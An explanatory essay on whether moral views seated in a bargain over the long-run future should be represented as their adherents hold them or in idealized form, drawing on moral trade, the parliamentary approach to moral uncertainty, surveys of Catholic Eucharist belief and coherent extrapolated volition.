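# Representing Moral Views in a Bargain: As Their Adherents Hold Them, or Idealized

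## What does it mean to give a moral view a seat in a bargain?

People who disagree about what is good or right must often decide something together. Several philosophers have proposed that they, or the moral views they hold, should do so by bargaining. A moral view here is a body of judgments and principles about what is good or right, such as a philosopher's theory or a living tradition. Each view has a seat, a place in the bargain with a weight that determines how much the view can get. A delegate, which may be a person, an institution or a machine, speaks and trades for it. Before the bargaining starts, someone has to decide what each delegate stands for.

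Three parties might bargain over how to divide the planets and stars that humanity may one day reach. One is a religious tradition whose members want worship to continue and holy places to survive. Another is an environmental ethic whose adherents want ecosystems left alone. The third is total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total wellbeing, counting everyone who ever lives.

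The simplest course is to seat a view as held, meaning as its living adherents believe it now, with its errors, gaps and internal disagreements. Suppose most environmentalists believe that fire only ever harms a forest. Their delegate will spend bargaining power on putting fires out. An idealized view is the view as it would be after some specified correction or reflection. A delegate for the idealized environmental ethic would know that some forests need fire to regenerate, so it would let those forests burn and use the bargaining power for something else. The seat could also go to an unheld view, which has no living adherents because it has died out, nobody holds it yet, or nobody has ever thought of it. For example, settlers on a distant moon may one day have an ethic about its ice and craters that no one on Earth would now recognise, and a delegate could represent that ethic.

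The other two seats could also be filled in several ways. The religious seat could go to the faith as the congregation practises it, to the faith after its scholars have corrected a mistranslated commandment, or to a religion whose last worshipper died long ago. Utilitarianism can be stated in one sentence, but people who accept that sentence may not agree on what it requires. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that two convinced classical utilitarians could still disagree about what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best. These disagreements matter a great deal when utilitarians have a galaxy's resources to use.

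### Moral trade

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes a bargain between two friends with different moral views, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because of how much animals suffer in the meat industry, and she gives about $100 a year to charities that fight poverty. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to such charities and eats meat, because animals do not count in his moral theory. Neither persuades the other of anything, but they agree that she will give 1 percent of her income to fight global poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Either can end the deal at any time, and once a year they ask each other how they are keeping up. Paul thinks the several hundred extra dollars for the poor are well worth a small sacrifice, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest price.

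Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. It can work even between people whose views are nearly opposite. In one of his examples, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher $1,000 to a gun control charity. They agree to send both sums to Oxfam instead, since each prefers that to donations that would offset each other.

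Ord plots every arrangement open to two parties as a point, scored by each party's moral view. One point is the default, which is what happens if they do not trade. Neither party will freely accept less than the default gives them, so the possible deals are the points that both views rank at least as high as the default. A neutral onlooker would hope for a deal that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other arrangement does better on one view without doing worse on the other. Several deals may qualify, and which one the parties reach depends on how they negotiate.

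For most of the paper Ord measures the gains by the views that the trading parties endorse, whether or not those views are correct, so each view is represented as it is held. Suppose instead that Paul, after careful reflection, would come to think that animals matter and would give up meat for that reason. A delegate for the reflective Paul would have nothing to offer Victoria, because he would already want Paul to stop eating meat, and she would have no reason to trade. Ord makes a related point about trust when he says that Victoria has to believe Paul would not have become a vegetarian anyway. Ord turns only at the end to views that nobody at the table holds, and which therefore have no delegate. If there is an objectively correct morality, he says, a trade could make things worse by its standards even if no one holds it. He thinks this unlikely, since people's moral views probably cluster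 somewhere near the correct one.

### The parliamentary approach

The parliamentary approach is a response to moral uncertainty, the situation of someone who has to act without knowing which moral theory is right. The negotiation takes place in that person's head. Bostrom (2009) presented the approach in *Moral uncertainty*, a short blog post about joint work with Ord, as a kind of metaphor that "seems to get things roughly right". Newberry and Ord (2021) set it out in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

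The person begins by giving each theory a credence, a percentage that expresses how confident she is in it. Each theory gets delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its credence, so a theory she finds 30 percent likely gets 30 seats in a hundred. The delegates can negotiate by swapping a vote on one question for a vote on another, proposing new options, or agreeing to back a compromise. Each delegate then casts a single vote, believing that a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

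If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes wins, a theory with 51 seats could ignore all the others. Because they believe that a lottery will decide and that every vote shifts the odds, even a large majority has reason to offer a small minority something in return for its votes. The option with the most votes is chosen in the end so that the person doesn't risk the lottery landing on one that almost no delegate supported. Newberry and Ord admit that members of a real parliament would eventually see through this, but the delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they don't.

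Their worked example is Kira choosing her dinner. She divides her credence among four theories, which are represented as follows in a parliament of a hundred members.

| Theory | Delegates | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare (only human wellbeing counts) | 40 | Pork pie, which Kira would enjoy most |
| Vertebrate Welfare (pigs count, the welfare of clams is negligible) | 30 | Linguine with clams |
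| Animal Welfare (all animals count) | 10 | Lentil curry |
| No Pork (eating pork is always wrong) | 20 | Linguine or curry |

If Kira followed the theory she finds most likely, she would order the pork pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order the linguine, which she thinks has a 50 percent chance of being permissible. In the parliament, sixty delegates strongly oppose the pie and have good reason to bargain votes away from it. The ten from Animal Welfare do the same against the clams. No delegate strongly objects to the lentil curry, though few rank it first, and Newberry and Ord conclude that the parliament would most plausibly settle on it. They base this on a judgment about how imaginary delegates would behave and do not claim to derive it formally. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Cotton-Barratt and Greaves, 2023) replaces the vote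 with a standard formula from bargaining theory.

A theory with low credence can also prevail on the issues that matter most by its standards. Bostrom imagines someone who gives 90 percent credence to egoism and 10 percent to total utilitarianism. The parliament would let this person live mostly selfishly, but the utilitarian delegates would give up influence on other issues to secure a donation to research on existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

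The outcome at Kira's table depends on what the delegates want, which the example stipulates. Vertebrate Welfare treats the welfare of clams as negligible. Suppose this rests on a mistaken factual belief about what clams can feel. With that belief corrected, Vertebrate Welfare would want what Animal Welfare wants, and the curry would have 40 sure votes before any bargaining, as many as the pie.

### One person who is unsure, and many who disagree

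Kira's parliament and the deal between Victoria and Paul work in much the same way, but the parties are of different kinds. Kira is a single agent who does not know which moral theory is right, and the seats in her parliament belong to theories. In the deal, the seats belong to Victoria and Paul themselves, who disagree with each other though each may be quite sure of their own view.

The weights therefore have different sources. Kira's come from her own confidence in each view, while weights among people might come from numbers, wealth, power or some principle of fairness. Ord notes that it is unclear how to weight views by probability or popularity, even just to add up the gains from trade. He also notes that moral uncertainty has nothing corresponding to the default option. Paul can go back to eating meat whenever he likes, but the No Pork delegates exist only in Kira's deliberations and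 have no default to return to.

These differences change what is at stake in choosing whom or what a delegate speaks for. When Kira learns that clams suffer, correcting Vertebrate Welfare wrongs nobody. She wants to know what is right, so the accidental errors of a theory are of little use to her, and if two versions both seem plausible she can divide her credence and seat both. Newberry and Ord count it as a strength of the approach that she need not decide what makes two versions the same theory: 90 utilitarian delegates, or nine from each of ten varieties that agree about the choice at hand, have the same effect. An unheld view can get in on the same terms, since what it needs is a share of Kira's credence and not a congregation. (A view that nobody has thought of is harder, because Kira cannot assign a definite credence to something she has never considered.)

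If the seats belong to people, a believer may object that the delegate for an improved version of her faith does not speak for her. She may also have cause to complain if the delegate follows her stated view and bargains for something she wants only because of a mistake. If every seat belongs to a living person, it is also hard to see whose seat a view that no one holds could occupy.

Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) identifies three choices that designers cannot avoid if an AI is to follow the combined moral views of society: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). Whether an unheld view gets a seat is largely a question of standing, and whether a delegate follows people's present opinions or their improved ones is a question of measurement. Baum argues that someone must make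 these choices before the process starts, because the process cannot choose its own members. For example, men had to vote before women could get the vote. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025), by Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik, similarly argues that replacing a moral theory with the combined preferences of many people moves the hard moral commitments elsewhere and often hides them.

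### Idealizing people and idealizing views

When the seat belongs to a tradition with living members, "idealize" can mean two things. One can idealize the adherents by asking what these particular people would believe after a specified correction or period of reflection, though they might then no longer hold the view. One can also idealize the view itself by asking what its best version is, whatever its present adherents would come to believe. A scholar could try to answer the second question even for a faith whose every member would lose their belief on reflection.

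Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, distinguish idealized agents from extrapolated ones. An idealized agent is a version of someone with certain ideal characteristics, such as knowing every logical truth or thinking infinitely fast, and it does not matter how that version came about. An extrapolated agent is what the person would be like after certain changes or experiences, so the starting point and the path matter, and the result need not be ideal in any way. A novice who spent ten years in a monastery might come out wiser or merely more stubborn, and either would be an extrapolated version of that person. Muehlhauser and Williamson then use "idealized" loosely for both kinds, as most writers do. The distinction is easier to apply to people than to views, because a view does not undergo experiences. Extrapolating a view would mean something like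 predicting how a tradition will develop.

Muehlhauser and Williamson write about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an advanced AI should do what people would agree in wanting if they knew more and had reflected longer. Bargaining can enter CEV at more than one point. Muehlhauser and Williamson consider a parliament for a single person, made up of simulated versions of that person who vote and trade with one another. These versions are extrapolated from different moments of the person's life and along different paths. They also cite Nick Tarleton's suggestion to first extrapolate each human being separately, through factual correction and reflection, and only then have the extrapolated versions negotiate, rather than people as they are now.

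### Sharing out the future after advanced AI

Moorhouse and MacAskill think a very good future is more likely to come from trade between moral views than from everyone coming to agree. They imagine a group with common-sense ideals turning the Milky Way into its utopia while a group of total utilitarians gets every other galaxy within reach, so that each ends up with nearly everything it could want. How much a bargain yields depends on what the parties want. Two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. What the parties want may also depend on when someone asks them. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that superintelligent AI would let each person run billions of simulated processes of reflection from different starting points, and they doubt the results would agree. They also suspect that many people would refuse to be guided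 by the results, and would accept only reflection that cannot lead away from a starting commitment such as a religion or environmentalism. The same bargaining procedure could therefore divide the galaxies quite differently depending on whether the delegates represent people before or after this reflection. Waiting until afterwards could also prevent some agreements. According to Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), which concerns deals over a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), two great powers might agree to share future resources while neither knows which of them will dominate, but the stronger would lose its reason to agree once it knew.

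## What would it mean to represent a view as its adherents hold it?

Deciding that delegates will speak for people as they are now, before any long reflection, leaves open what a delegate should say. The Catholic Church has official teachings, a core of members who go to Mass every week, and a larger number who seldom go. A delegate for Catholicism as its adherents hold it could represent the official doctrine, the beliefs of the average member, the beliefs of the committed core, or the spread of opinion among all members, with each camp getting its share of influence.

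Doctrine is the easiest of these to find out, because the Church prints it in a catechism. But a delegate who follows the catechism may defend things that most members do not believe or have never heard of. Many moral views, such as environmentalism, have no catechism and nobody with the authority to write one. Learning what the average member believes requires a survey, and the answer may depend on how the interviewer asks the question. Identifying the committed core requires choosing a mark of commitment. Weekly attendance leaves out believers who stay at home, and agreement with doctrine guarantees that the core will agree with doctrine. The spread of opinion keeps the most information, but it gives the delegate several sets of instructions at once.

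### American Catholics and the Eucharist

The Catholic Church teaches that during Mass the bread and wine of Communion become the body and blood of Christ. Theologians call this transubstantiation, and say that the "substance" of the bread changes while its "accidents", such as its look and taste, stay the same. A delegate would need to know whether Catholics believe this, because in Catholic teaching only a priest can bring the change about. If Catholics see the bread as a symbol, the delegate could accept recorded services instead of priests in remote space settlements and ask for little in return, but if they believe it becomes the body of Christ, the delegate should give up a great deal to keep a priest within reach of every Catholic.

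In a Pew Research Center survey reported in Smith (2019), *Just one-third of U.S. Catholics agree with their church*, Catholics were given two options: 31 percent said that the bread and wine "actually become" the body and blood of Christ, and 69 percent said that they are symbols. Pew also asked what the Church teaches, and found that 43 percent of Catholics held the symbolic view and thought the Church taught it, while 22 percent knew the teaching and rejected it. Among those who went to Mass every week, 37 percent did not accept the doctrine.

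Three days later the Center for Applied Research in the Apostolate (CARA), a Georgetown University centre that does social research on the Catholic Church, questioned the wording. CARA's *Real Presence or "Actual Presence"* (2019) points out that a Catholic can believe the doctrine and still balk at "actually", since nobody expects to see blood cells in the wine under a microscope. In a 2011 survey that used "really become" instead, 63 percent had said they believed the doctrine. CARA presented its explanation as a hunch it still had to test.

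Gray (2023), in *Eucharist Beliefs*, reports a 2022 survey that CARA ran with the research organisation NORC, which asked the same 1,031 Catholics about the Eucharist in three ways. Asked to say in their own words what happens to the bread and wine, 35 percent described Christ as present. When they chose between written statements, 44 percent did. Asked simply whether they believed that Christ is truly present, 57 percent said yes. Gray then looked at each person's answers together and counted 64 percent as believers.

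This last count is generous. According to Church Life Journal's *What do Catholics really know and believe about the Eucharist*, 25.2 percent affirmed the belief on all three questions and 35.8 percent on none, so the 64 percent must include everyone who affirmed it at least once. About 12 percent chose the statement that Christ is only symbolically present, then said on the next question that he is truly present. Some of them may have seen no conflict, because in Catholic teaching the bread and wine are symbols and also more than symbols. Others may just have agreed with the only belief the question mentioned.

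The most direct test of the wording comes from Vinea Research, a Catholic market-research firm. For *Do Catholics Truly Believe in the Real Presence?* (2024), it divided some 2,260 Catholics who attend Mass at least once a year into two groups. In the group that answered Pew's question, 41 percent chose the Church's position, compared with 69 percent in the group that answered a revised question. The gap is too large to put down to chance, but the firm changed several things at once, so their effects cannot be separated. Its revised answer for the Church's position was that Jesus is "truly present in" the bread and wine, with nothing about their becoming anything, and its symbolic answer now added that Jesus is not truly present. The revised answer for the Church's position may also be easier to accept for reasons other than clarity, since a Lutheran who rejects transubstantiation could choose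 it. The firm drew its sample from a consumer panel, and it suspects the true figure lies between its own and Pew's.

| Survey | What counted as belief | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American National Election Study, 2008 | Yes to whether the bread and wine become the body and blood | 74% |
| Survey of 2011 | Yes to "really become" | 63% |
| Smith, 2019 | "Actually become", chosen over "symbols" | 31% |
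| Gray, 2022 | Described in the person's own words | 35% |
| Gray, 2022 | Chosen from a list of statements | 44% |
| Gray, 2022 | Yes to "truly present" | 57% |
| *Do Catholics Truly Believe in the Real Presence?*, Mass-goers, 2022 | "Actually become", chosen over "symbols" | 41% |
| *Do Catholics Truly Believe in the Real Presence?*, Mass-goers, 2022 | "Truly present", chosen over "not truly present" | 69% |

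Smith told The Washington Times (2024) that he had every reason to think people understood Pew's question, and that he would be surprised if new wording made much difference, though he was willing to test it. In the same article, CARA's director, Thomas Gaunt, complained that Pew had confused a lack of knowledge with disagreement. That is a fair criticism of the headline, but Smith's own figures distinguish the two. Like the other surveys, they show that most Catholics who reject the doctrine do not know the Church teaches it. The share of Catholics who knowingly reject it was 4 percent in 2011, 22 percent in Pew's survey and 9 percent in Gray's.

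Catholics who believe the bread of the Eucharist is only a symbol, and think the Church teaches this, are the hardest for a delegate to represent. Some of them may hold this view because they want to believe whatever the Church teaches and are mistaken about what that is. The delegate must then either repeat their opinion and go against their wish to be orthodox, or follow that wish and contradict what they say. Finding out which matters more to them would require telling them what the Church teaches and asking again, which is already a step towards correcting their view.

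Church Life Journal's *The Theological Foundations of Eucharistic Beliefs* makes a more basic objection to the Pew poll, that the ability to spell out a belief may not be the best measure of faith. A delegate who went by conduct instead would still not get a single answer, because in Gray's survey 49 percent always take Communion when they attend Mass, but only 17 percent attend every week.

### Two answers from the same person

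Researchers who use a survey to record people's beliefs assume that each person has one belief on the subject. Barrett and Keil (1996), in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, tested this assumption by studying university students' ideas of God. They worried about what they called "theological correctness", the tendency of people asked directly about God to give answers that fit an abstract theology. In a questionnaire, 17 of 18 students agreed that God knows everything and can do several mental tasks at once.

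The same students listened to eight short stories. In one, a boy gets his leg stuck between rocks in a river and prays. God is answering another prayer elsewhere in the world, but before long pushes one of the rocks aside. The students then had to say whether particular details had been in the story, such as that God had just finished answering the other prayer when he helped the boy. This was not in the story, but someone who pictures God as dealing with one thing at a time may remember it. The students were right 38.8 percent of the time on items of this kind, where the correct answer was always no, compared with 86.2 percent on the plain facts of the stories. Another group first wrote about whether God can be in two places or do many things at once, which raised accuracy on the God items only to 47.3 percent.

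Barrett and Keil concluded that people use a humanlike God in everyday thinking, whatever they say they believe. Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in God concepts*, thinks that the stories themselves produced much of this result. In the river story, *though* God was answering another prayer, he responded *before long*. Those words make sense only if being busy elsewhere might have delayed him, so a student who infers a delay may simply have understood the wording. In a later version of the experiment, students read about invented beings with godlike powers and kept a description of the beings in front of them. These students very rarely made the mistake of giving the beings human limits.

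The sample was also small, and many of the students were atheists or agnostics who answered on the assumption that God exists, so the experiment shows more about how people handle the idea of God than about what believers believe. Still, Westh agrees that people have several, often contradictory, ideas of their gods and use different ones on different occasions. A delegate who relies on questionnaires will tend to represent the version believers give when they are being careful. That may be the right version, since it is probably the one they would defend, but they have already tidied it up a little.

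### When members hold only part of a view

Utilitarianism has no formal membership, so representing it as its adherents hold it requires a test of who counts as a utilitarian. Psychologists have often used dilemmas in which a person can kill one stranger to save several. Kahane, Everett, Earp and colleagues (2018) argued in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* that these dilemmas capture only half of the theory. Utilitarians accept harming one person to help more, but they also care equally about everyone's wellbeing, including that of distant strangers. The researchers built the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, nine statements that people rate, to measure the two attitudes separately.

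In the general public, impartial concern and acceptance of harm were largely independent, but moral philosophers who had one attitude tended to have the other. Among the public, people with more empathic concern scored higher on impartial concern and lower on accepting harm, and acceptance of harm was associated with mild psychopathic traits. These results show that using a test based on dilemmas to choose utilitarianism's representatives in the bargain would select many people who don't much share the theory's concern for strangers. They don't show that convinced utilitarians outside philosophy departments hold only half of the theory, because the scale measures leanings in the general public.

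Averages can misrepresent a group's moral views. Suppose that 60 people in a group of 100 accept harming one person to save more, that 60 accept equal concern for strangers, and that the two attitudes are independent. Only about 36 people hold both (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36), so a delegate who follows the majority on each question will defend a combination that almost two thirds of the group reject.

Representing the spread of opinion avoids this because it counts people rather than separate answers. In a parliament like Newberry and Ord's, 25 of every 100 delegates in the Catholic seat could represent those who affirmed the doctrine every time, and 36 could represent those who never did. The other 39 would represent people who affirmed it on some questions but not on others. Anyone writing instructions for those 39 would have to decide which of these people's answers to believe.

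### What adherents have never thought about

Most adherents of most views have no opinion on much of what a bargain over the long-run future would have to settle. The open questions include whether people may create digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers), what they would owe such minds, how many people there should be, and what anyone should do with galaxies that nobody will reach for millions of years. Forethought observes that there is little active agreement on issues like these, often because many people have no views about them.

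Forethought argues that agreement on familiar questions is not much help. Health and wealth serve almost any goal, so people with very different values can favour them. But someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks getting what one wants matters will disagree once technology can perfect either kind of life.

A delegate that must represent its adherents' present opinions will sometimes face an item on which they have none. One option is to treat them as indifferent and trade away their say on it for something they do care about. An environmentalist delegate might then trade every claim outside the solar system for one more forest reserve. This is a good deal if environmentalists don't care what happens there, but a terrible one if they have never thought about it.

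The delegate could instead ask the adherents. But American Catholics have had their whole lives to form a view about the bread and wine at Mass, and changing the question still moved the result by 28 points. Answers about digital minds might depend mostly on the wording. The remaining option is to work out what the adherents' existing principles imply. An environmentalist who values untouched ecosystems might or might not value an untouched planet with no life on it. A delegate who chooses between these readings is developing the view beyond what anyone now believes, and so has started to idealize it.

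### Reasons to seat people as they are

The main argument for representing views as held is that people are owed a say as they are. Citizens don't have to pass an exam before they vote, and a bargain that admits only improved versions of people leaves out the actual people. Isaiah Berlin similarly warned about rulers who coerce people in the name of their "real" selves. On this argument, adherents with no opinion on digital minds still have a right to be asked, and to have time and information before they answer. Factual errors are harder to handle. The environmentalists in the previous section want healthy forests but think fire only ever harms a forest, so a delegate who follows their instructions will get them unhealthy ones. The delegate could explain this and ask again without disrespecting them, but there may be too many adherents or questions to do that.

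Another argument is that adherents have to live with the deal, so it should suit them as they are now, and not only because they might otherwise refuse to comply. This is a strong reason to follow present opinion about parishes, forests or schools. It is much weaker for questions about a galaxy that no living adherent will ever visit, and adherents tend to be silent on such questions anyway. Adherents would also have to live with any mistakes that came from following their present opinion, which counts against following it.

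If a delegate speaks for what people now think, they can check its work. A Catholic who learns that the delegate has traded away priests in the outer settlements can compare this with her own opinion and complain. A delegate representing an idealized Catholicism could reply that she would approve if she had reflected longer, and she would have no way to test that claim. Idealization in general faces this difficulty of justifying a corrected view to the people it is meant to serve. However, adherents can check a delegate only where they already have opinions, so they could not check it on the largest questions. They may also replace a delegate that is right, such as the forest delegate that lets some fires burn, with one that puts out every fire.

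A last argument is that nobody gains power by rewriting the adherents, because there is no idealized version to write. The surveys suggest that this is only partly true. Whoever chooses between "actually" and "truly", or between all baptised Catholics and weekly Mass-goers, has considerable influence over what the delegate will say. People can also reshape a view before the bargaining starts. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If present opinion determined what each delegate may ask for, rivals would have a reason to apply similar pressure. Still, this kind of power is easier to resist than an idealizer's. Pew published its questions, and two organisations that disagreed with them could run their own surveys.

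### Liberalism as an alternative to reflection

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib defend institutions that work with people's actual choices. They argue that markets under democratic government are the best way to run even a far future with advanced AI and settled galaxies. They call two recent proposals "faint-heartedly liberal", meaning that the proposals sound liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice.

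MacAskill's viatopia is an intermediate state from which society can steer towards a wonderful outcome. Formally, it is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Goldstein and Salib imagine a small group with good morals that plans to seize power. The coup has a 20 percent chance of bringing a society worth 50 percent of the maximum, so its expected value is 10 percent. Keeping markets and democracy would certainly bring a society worth 45 percent. But only the coup could lead to a viatopia, and Goldstein and Salib say they aren't sure which option a viatopian should choose.

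The other proposal is the long reflection of Ord and MacAskill, a period in which a safe society works out what is good before it does anything irreversible. Goldstein and Salib calculate that an economy growing 3 percent a year becomes about 360 times larger in 200 years. A society that wanted to reflect for two centuries before changes that large would therefore have to block even modest growth, and might have to ban space settlement and AI development. They add that if the long reflection just means continued public argument, liberal societies have been doing that for centuries.

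This defence of relying on actual choices differs from the arguments above. Goldstein and Salib claim that markets and democracy have the highest expected value for social welfare, not that people have a right to be represented as they are, and they would presumably give up these institutions for something that reliably did better. Their argument for markets treats welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, and they concede that permanently entrenching one set of values would be more worrying if welfare consists in something else, such as pleasure or friendship. They also doubt that groups with different values need an AI to enforce a bargain between them, since contracts, elections and legislation already let people make commitments.

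Their account suggests an answer to the silence problem. They draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek for the idea that some information about what people want does not exist until people face real options at real prices. Nobody would have to write down an environmentalist position on distant planets today. Environmentalists could decide once the planets were within reach, and change their minds if the results were bad. But this works only for decisions that come up gradually and that people can reverse. It also leaves out anyone who cannot choose or complain, such as, in Forethought's example, digital minds designed never to object to their treatment.

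Goldstein and Salib also consider having a superintelligent AI do the reflection, which might do millions of years' worth of thinking in an hour. If its conclusions were very different from what people believe, society could force everyone to obey them, which would be illiberal. Alternatively, the AI could argue for them in public, with no special power to put them into effect. Goldstein and Salib favour public argument but are unsure that it would change much, because the AI might struggle to persuade people. If it failed, delegates bound to represent people's current views would keep bargaining for those views, even if the AI was right.

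## Why idealize a view, and how far?

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the liquid in front of him is gin, when it is petrol. The man wants to mix it with tonic and drink it, but Williams thought it odd to say that he has a reason to. He wants this drink only because he mistakes it for gin. A friend who knows what is in the bottle helps him by taking it away, and he will thank her once she explains.

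Adherents of a moral view can demand something that defeats their own aims because they have the facts wrong. Environmentalists who want every forest fire put out make this mistake. Suppose they also demand that someone plant trees across a plain because they believe loggers cleared a forest there long ago. In fact the plain has been grassland for thousands of years, and most of its plants and birds could not live in shade. The environmentalists want ecosystems to stay as nature made them, and planting the trees would destroy one.

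In both cases the correction gives people more of what they already want. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, notes that the gin drinker is wrong only about the means to an end he already has. Sobel also imagines someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tasted it. Learning what it tastes like would give him a new desire. Idealizing a view can likewise help its adherents get what they are after, or it can change what they are after, which is much harder to defend.

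### From Sidgwick to Railton

Philosophers developed the idea mainly to explain what is good for a single person. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered defining a man's good as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of the actions open to him. The forecast had to be "emotional as well as intellectual", so a man choosing a career would need to know how the work would feel as well as what it paid. In 1971 John Rawls identified a person's good with the plan of life they would choose after reflecting carefully on all the relevant facts and on what it would be like to carry out each plan.

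In 1979, Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive "cognitive psychotherapy," in which a person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly. The repetition matters because a desire or aversion can remain after the belief that caused it is gone. Someone whose parents taught her to despise manual work may know there is nothing wrong with it and still feel ashamed to do it. Brandt thought such an aversion could fade if she kept bringing the facts to mind.

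Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and reasoned without mistakes. Muehlhauser and Williamson explain why it helps to ask what he would want *himself* to want. Someone going to the cinema should look up when the film starts. A fully informed version of him already knows, so he doesn't want to look it up, but he would want his uninformed self to. Railton's informed self is in effect an adviser, and Connie Rosati called accounts of this kind ideal advisor theories. She and Sobel both doubted that any adviser could know what all of a person's possible lives would be like.

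A delegate for a moral view is more like Railton's adviser than like a perfectly informed adherent. An environmentalist who knew everything would not need ecology teachers herself, but her delegate should still bargain for some because the people who will manage the land need them.

The formulas differ in how much they require. According to Sobel, Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs, while David Lewis required a completely accurate imagination but not knowledge of every truth. John Harsanyi required full information, the greatest possible care in reasoning, and the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice". Changing someone's state of mind is quite different from correcting their beliefs, but it is easy to move from one to the other without noticing.

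### A ladder of changes

An idealizer could make each of these changes separately. Starting with the one that interferes least, and taking the environmental ethic as the example, they are:

1. Correct the facts. The delegate knows that the plain was never a forest and stops asking for trees.
2. Repair the inferences. Some adherents reason that draining one small wetland makes no noticeable difference to migrating birds, so draining a hundred of them one at a time makes no difference either. This does not follow, and a delegate who sees the mistake will oppose the whole series.
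3. Fill gaps from the view's own principles. No adherent has an opinion about microbes under the ice of a distant moon. But if they value ecosystems as communities of living things that arose without human help, the microbes qualify, and the delegate will ask settlers to stay off the ice.
4. Add time and arguments. The adherents, or simulations of them, spend centuries considering every argument they can find. One is that most wild animals die young, often painfully, so protecting a wilderness also protects a great deal of suffering. Some adherents reject the argument, and others come to favour helping the animals.
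5. Change the adherents' character. Some of them want to ban snowmobiles from every park, partly because they cannot stand the people who ride them. If they were more patient and knew this about themselves, they might allow snowmobiles in a few.
6. Revise the basic values. The adherents decide that ecosystems matter only because of the animals in them that can feel. Their delegate now bargains to replace wild savanna with parkland where nothing starves.

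Light idealization corrects a view's factual errors, repairs its inferences, and fills gaps where its principles settle the question. They settle it for the microbes, but not for a planet with no life at all. Deep idealization begins with extra time and arguments, because nobody can then promise that the view's basic values will stay the same. Centuries of argument may change those values even if the idealizer doesn't intend it.

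Even light idealization can change a view a great deal. Correcting a belief about grassland leaves the environmental ethic intact because that belief was peripheral to it. But the religious tradition in the bargain rests on the belief that God exists. If an idealizer who was sure this is false corrected it as a factual error, nothing recognisable would remain of the view. A congregation's love of God is a basic value, but it cannot survive the loss of that belief. For views like this, an idealizer cannot both correct the facts and keep the values. The idealizer has to leave some factual beliefs alone, and the obvious ones are those that adherents would regard as part of the view itself.

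The same difficulty affects attempts to turn light idealization into a procedure. In what appears to be Yudkowsky's comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's article, he imagines an AI that models how a person makes decisions and separates the person's ultimate values from their beliefs about the world. The AI then replaces the person's beliefs with its own more accurate ones and runs the model again. If the person was about to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it was water, the corrected model chooses water. However, Yudkowsky expects an accurate model of human decisions to be very messy, and he thinks most of the practical difficulty lies in getting coherent advice out of it. It may also be impossible to separate a believer's values from their beliefs.

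### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) idealizes people's views further than any of the older formulas. Yudkowsky proposed it as the goal for an extremely advanced AI whose makers were very confident that they could give it a complicated goal, and he did not intend it for the first such machine. Extrapolating someone's volition can be simple, however. In an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work that includes notes by Yudkowsky, a friend asks you for orange juice, but the refrigerator has only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you think your friend would want it if they knew there was no orange juice.

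Yudkowsky asks what people would want if they knew more facts and what would result from each choice, if they considered more arguments, and if they knew themselves better and had somewhat more self-control. After hearing more arguments about what revenge does to civilizations, someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up. With more self-knowledge, a man who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, and thinks he does it out of goodness, might see how bitter he is towards people who wear them and stop. In 2004, Yudkowsky also asked what we would want if we "were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". These changes in character and shared experience could well lead to new basic values.

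The AI would then act only where the extrapolated wishes cohere, which roughly means that most people, once extrapolated, would want the same thing. Arbital gives the example of an AI that would turn everyone into paperclips, which nearly all humans would presumably want to prevent even after extrapolation. They might never agree about pizza toppings, so the AI would prevent the first outcome and let people choose their own toppings. If the extrapolated wishes didn't cohere about anything, the designers would probably have chosen a silly way to extrapolate and should reconsider it. But if a project went through a dozen definitions of CEV, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws nobody could see.

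CEV does not represent moral views directly, so the environmental ethic has influence only through people who would still care about ecosystems after extrapolation. These people could prevail even as a minority, because a strong wish held by a few can outweigh a weak wish held by many. For example, vegans should not need to seize control of the AI to protect animals, since few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence.

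Yudkowsky has since conceded that a group's influence depends a lot on how the bargaining is set up. In Bostrom's parliament, the delegates expect a lottery to decide if they cannot agree. Thomas Cederborg considered a case where 1 percent of people sincerely want to make a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. A 1 percent chance of hell would then cancel out the value of heaven (0.01 × 100 = 1), so the other 99 percent would be willing to give up everything to avoid the lottery. Yudkowsky agreed that this is more than enough reason not to start from a lottery. Extrapolation might remove the wish from most of these people, but nothing in the procedure guarantees it.

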